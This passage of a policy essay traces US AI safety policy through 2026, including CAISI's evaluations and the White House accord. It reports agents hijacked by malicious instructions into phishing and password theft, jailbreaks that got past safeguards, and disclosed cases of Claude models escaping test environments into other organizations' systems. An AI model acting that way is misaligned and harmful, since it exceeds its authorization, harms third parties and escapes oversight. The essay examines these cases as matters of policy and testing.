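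The framework's passage on fairness matters more in practice. Its definition of trustworthy AI includes fairness, "with managed harmful bias", according to AGORA's summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The Action Plan does not explicitly ask NIST to remove this passage. If NIST interpreted "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" broadly enough to remove it, organizations would lose useful advice about accuracy. For example, a hospital needs to know whether a diagnostic system makes more mistakes with some groups of patients, whatever its managers think about diversity programs.

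NIST had not published a revised framework more than a year after the plan. The diversity wording was still in the core in July 2026. In late August, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* stated that "A revised version is in progress", and NIST announced no new version when it updated its AI program page on 30 September.

The Wilson Center's audit found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public administrative output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented another 54. But many of the plan's recommendations involve power lines, data centers or foreign governments, and deleting a few phrases from a voluntary guide should be easier. The delay may be because NIST is rewriting more of the guide. All three proposed deletions concern social and environmental topics, and none affects testing for dangerous capabilities.

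### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, the day the plan came out, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Michigan Public (2025), he said at a summit in Washington that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI systems. The order stops federal agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism" as examples of such bias and calls these ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI".

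The obvious objection is that a government that judges models for ideology is itself pressuring speech. Tech Policy Press expected resistance from digital rights groups, which have long argued that the federal government should not police speech online, and noted that the order gave little detail on how officials would assess neutrality. The examples all come from the left, so a developer who wants a contract can easily guess which answers to change. Since developers often sell similar models to the government and the public, those changes could affect public users too. The Action Plan makes this more likely because it tells agencies to contract only with developers who ensure that "their systems" are objective, which could include systems the government never buys.

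The administration answers that it is acting as a customer. Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but must not buy ones that sacrifice truthfulness to ideology. He also told officials to let vendors meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the instructions and specifications behind a model's behavior. An agency that uses a chatbot to review benefit claims has good reason to reject a slanted one, and a company that refuses the terms loses a sale but can still publish its model.

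However, the same answer is an even stronger defense of AISI. If a condition on government purchases is not censorship, then neither is a voluntary test, since a company that declined the institute's tests did not lose a federal contract for declining.

The order also requires a good way to measure political bias, and Sacks's dispute with Anthropic shows that this is difficult. Sacks had separately accused the company of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. In reply, Amodei cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model at the time less politically biased than most of its major competitors. He conceded that no model is balanced in every reply, and said that anyone can pick out answers that make a model look slanted.

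To apply the order fairly, officials would have to ask each model many questions and agree in advance on what counts as a neutral answer. The charge of bias is therefore a reason to change some work on fairness and content and to measure its results more carefully, but not to stop testing whether models can help people build weapons.

In March 2026, the administration asked Congress to prevent censorship as part of a national policy framework for AI, according to the Wilson Center. A law that stopped officials from pressuring developers over lawful content would address Lutnick's complaint. It would also limit what Trump's appointees could demand of chatbot developers outside government contracts.

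## The safety work they kept and how it grew

Officials attacked safety policy in general but kept the part that tests models for dangerous abilities. Lutnick called the dangers that still counted "demonstrable risks". In the June 2025 U.S. Department of Commerce announcement where he complained of censorship, he gave three examples (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) but did not define the term.

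He probably meant that a risk counts if testers can show, in a controlled experiment, that a model has the ability that would make the harm possible. He can't have meant that a risk counts only once it has done harm, because his list includes biosecurity. Criminals already used AI in cyberattacks, but there was no publicly known attack with a pathogen that a chatbot had helped to make. Requiring a demonstration is sensible for an agency whose job is measurement. But the list of risks can still grow, because any danger becomes demonstrable once somebody designs a good test for it.

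### What the new mandate kept, added and dropped

Lutnick gave CAISI six duties. Three continued AISI's work and three were new.

| CAISI's duty | Compared with AISI |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Continued, with "security" in place of "safety" |
| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Continued, with the new focus on demonstrable risks |
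| Develop and run tests with other agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies | Continued |
| Assess American and rival countries' AI, the use of foreign systems and the state of international competition | New |
| Look for backdoors, other security flaws and foreign influence in rivals' systems | New |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help the United States dominate international standards | New |

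The August 2024 agreements already gave AISI access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. AISI's work with other agencies was also well established. The testing group it set up that November included the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories, NIST announced.

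The duty to oppose foreign regulation was the biggest change. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, in San Francisco. Seven months later, Lutnick asked the American institute to defend American companies against other governments' rules. That makes its job harder, because foreign governments have less reason to trust test results from an office that also has to promote American products.

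Lutnick dropped AISI's original task of developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, though other parts of NIST continued to work on deepfakes. He also dropped giving researchers places to evaluate new risks. CAISI could still study a new danger, but its mandate no longer included looking for dangers that nobody had yet demonstrated.

### Research and testing in the Action Plan

A month later, the White House conceded in the Action Plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. The plan therefore recommended a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It would cover interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), control systems,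 and robustness against attempts to make a model misbehave.

AI safety researchers had worked on all of these for years. The White House justified them by their military usefulness, since an unpredictable system is hard to use in defense or anywhere else "where lives are at stake". This is a good reason, and it undercuts the idea that safety and progress compete, because here safety research makes the technology usable.

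The plan also told NIST and CAISI to publish guidelines so that federal agencies could run their own evaluations, and told CAISI to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. It went further by suggesting that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. This could lead from voluntary tests to enforcement, as critics of AISI had feared.

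The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The risks included those on Lutnick's list as well as nuclear and radiological weapons. On biosecurity, the White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it wanted this enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. Biden's order had also used research funding to require screening. Officials were evidently willing to impose a binding safety rule when they considered the danger concrete enough.

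### An AISI test and a CAISI test

The office's evaluations show the change in its purpose most clearly. AISI and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model shortly before the company released it on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers hacking, biology, and software and AI development.

For the hacking test, AISI used 40 puzzles from public competitions in which players exploit software flaws to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked as an agent, running a command, reading the result and choosing its next step, for up to 100 messages. It had ten attempts at each puzzle and needed to succeed only once. The o1 model solved 18 of the 40 puzzles, or 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best older model. It solved three cryptography puzzles that none of the others had solved. In the rest of the testing, it performed about as well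 as the older models. When AISI asked it to improve other AI models, for example, it achieved on average 48 percent of the best human improvement, compared with 49 percent for the best older model.

In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as a sign that o1 was safe to release or as a reliable ranking of models. With only 40 puzzles, the report's formula gives o1's hacking score a standard error of about eight percentage points. The published scores for o1 on a set of British "apprentice" level puzzles also differ, at 46 percent in the technical report and 36 percent on NIST's web page. o1 did not beat the best older model in either version.

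CAISI's best-known evaluation appeared on 30 September 2025. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, all already public, with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks and also looked at cost, censorship and adoption. The main results were:

- **Ability:** The best American model did better on almost every benchmark. On software engineering and hacking it solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best.
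- **Cost:** One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.
- **Hijacking:** Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
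- **Jailbreaking:** With a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- **Political content:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

AISI tested o1's hacking skill to learn how dangerous a new American model might be, so it treated a high score as a possible warning. CAISI treated a low score as a shortcoming when it tested DeepSeek, because it was mostly asking whether customers should prefer American models to Chinese ones. Lutnick answered that question in NIST's announcement, saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

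The security results are still useful to a company choosing a model. But weak safeguards were not unique to Chinese models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that in late 2024, AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks on an American model and got past its safeguards in most cases. American developers may have improved their safeguards a great deal by the following autumn, but the two tests differed too much to measure the improvement.

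CAISI's next major evaluation of DeepSeek was less flattering to American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, put the Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier but found it cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the 2025 finding on cost. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that favored either side. Its decision to publish an unwelcome result is good evidence that its staff were measuring honestly, regardless of what their secretary wanted.

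### Where does loss of human control fall?

In 2025, Trump officials treated AI escaping human control as worth researching but did not list it among the dangers to test for. Biden's drafters had listed it beside weapons and cyberattacks, but Lutnick left it out of his examples. Kratsios complained about AISI's tests for existential risks, to which loss of control is central. The Action Plan still called for research on AI control.

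That position is hard to defend if a risk counts as demonstrable whenever an experiment can show it. A tester can put a model in a sealed computer environment, give it an ordinary task and see whether it breaks out. By September 2026 the companies had shown this risk by accident. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

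An official could classify these incidents as cybersecurity, which was on the list from the start. But AISI's 40 puzzles would not have predicted them, because those puzzles measure how well a model can hack when asked. To find out whether a model will hack unasked, testers also need to study its behavior, and Lutnick's three examples give them little guidance on how.

### The order of 2 June 2026

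AI models were also quickly getting better at hacking. In CAISI's May 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of a set of difficult hacking challenges, while an Anthropic model about two months old solved 46 percent. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* attributes the order that followed to growing concern about cybersecurity and national security.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, raised concerns. BGR, a lobbying firm, describes the final order as a scaled-back version of the May draft. However, Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, both call it nearly identical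 to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The objections seem to have delayed the order by twelve days without changing much of it.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals mostly with defending computer systems. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen federal networks and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate the search for software flaws. He also told officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can choose to give the government early access to them. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

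Computing power triggered Biden's reporting duty. Trump's threshold is better because it tests ability directly, but it covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Biden required companies to hand over information, while Trump asked for the model itself and let them refuse.

Commentators disagreed about how large a change this was. Cameron (2026) was headlined *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, while Built In saw a "modest shift". For the companies, the change was closer to modest, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving the government early access to their models since 2024. But the president had now asked for this access himself and brought in the NSA to decide which models needed it.

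### The unpublished testing framework

Trump gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary arrangement, and they finished roughly on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Industry partners were to discuss it at the White House the next day. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework "remains hidden" from the public.

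It makes sense to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, and a hacker could learn which attacks worry the government. Those risks don't apply to the general terms, such as how long a review takes, which agency keeps the model and what happens if officials find something alarming. Without knowing those terms, outsiders couldn't tell whether the arrangement was a serious check or a formality. The administration, which had objected to Biden's policies as government control over AI, was now agreeing on the rules with companies in private.

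### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The hacking incidents led to a broader set of commitments on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of checks for companies that train frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
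2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the others and receives their reports.

Banks have long used similar layers, and the design is sensible because each group can catch another's mistakes. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

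Vance's question from Paris applies here too, because six very large companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards for their own industry. The companies were close to the president. According to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended the signing, and he and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. A smaller competitor could reasonably worry about the minimum standards such a group will set for everyone.

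Trump also told reporters he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Within a week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" instead (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its leaders are Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor, and it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, which may explain why the accord's system of auditors and board committees so closely resembles financial regulation.

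### A change of mind?

Officials presented all this as a continuation of their policy. Trump opened the June order by crediting America's lead to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and he again attacked the constraints Biden had placed on developers. He then wrote that advanced AI also creates "new national security considerations". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), likewise pairs cybersecurity with global leadership. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists the June order with those of 2025, under a single introduction about a race for global dominance.

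The view that the policy stayed the same while the models became more dangerous is largely fair. Lutnick's list in June 2025 included cybersecurity, Vance had said that not all safety concerns would go out the window, and every new commitment from the companies was voluntary.

But some positions did change. In July 2025 Kratsios wanted NIST to define good evaluations and leave industry to run them, whereas the 2026 order has the government run its own classified tests. The accord's clause on alignment is an even clearer departure. In 2025 officials had mocked the worry that AI systems might pursue their own goals, but fourteen months after Kratsios complained about "x-risk evals", the president signed the accord and with it asked companies to monitor for such behavior. Changing course after the incidents was reasonable, but it would have been more useful to acknowledge the change, because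 companies and agencies would have known which earlier objections to safety work still applied.

Trump instead changed the vocabulary again. He signed the order on "super intelligence" the same day as the accord, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Researchers normally reserve that term for systems far more capable than people, and the supposedly speculative warnings were about those systems.

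### Who controls the testers?

CAISI, the testing office, did not clearly gain from this growth. Trump's June order never mentions it. NIST's director only consults on the design of the tests, and the NSA makes the main decision. Chris Fall's resignation in July also left CAISI without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a reason for the resignation, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026).

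The center continued to assess Chinese models. On 17 July, four days before the news of Fall's departure, NIST (2026) released an assessment of another one, GLM-5.2, and found that it may be more resistant to hijacking than other open Chinese models. That summer the public could read the center's detailed findings about Chinese systems, but the framework for testing American ones stayed secret.

The objection about independence is mainly about this imbalance. A government test is valuable because people expect officials to report bad news about a powerful company. If the testers answer to the White House, or need its permission to publish, people have less reason to expect this, especially when the president has close ties to the companies and has built his policy around American leadership. An office with no permanent director also finds it harder to resist pressure.

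The administration says the work needs coordination. Trump wrote in the June order that the new security questions "require coordinated action across executive departments and agencies", and Lutnick's mandate had already required CAISI to work with the White House science office. This is partly right, because NIST lacks the NSA's knowledge of real cyberattacks, and AISI relied on NSA experts when it tested o1. But sharing experts doesn't require the White House to control the testers' appointments or publications. A director with a fixed term and a duty to publish unclassified results could coordinate with the NSA just as well.
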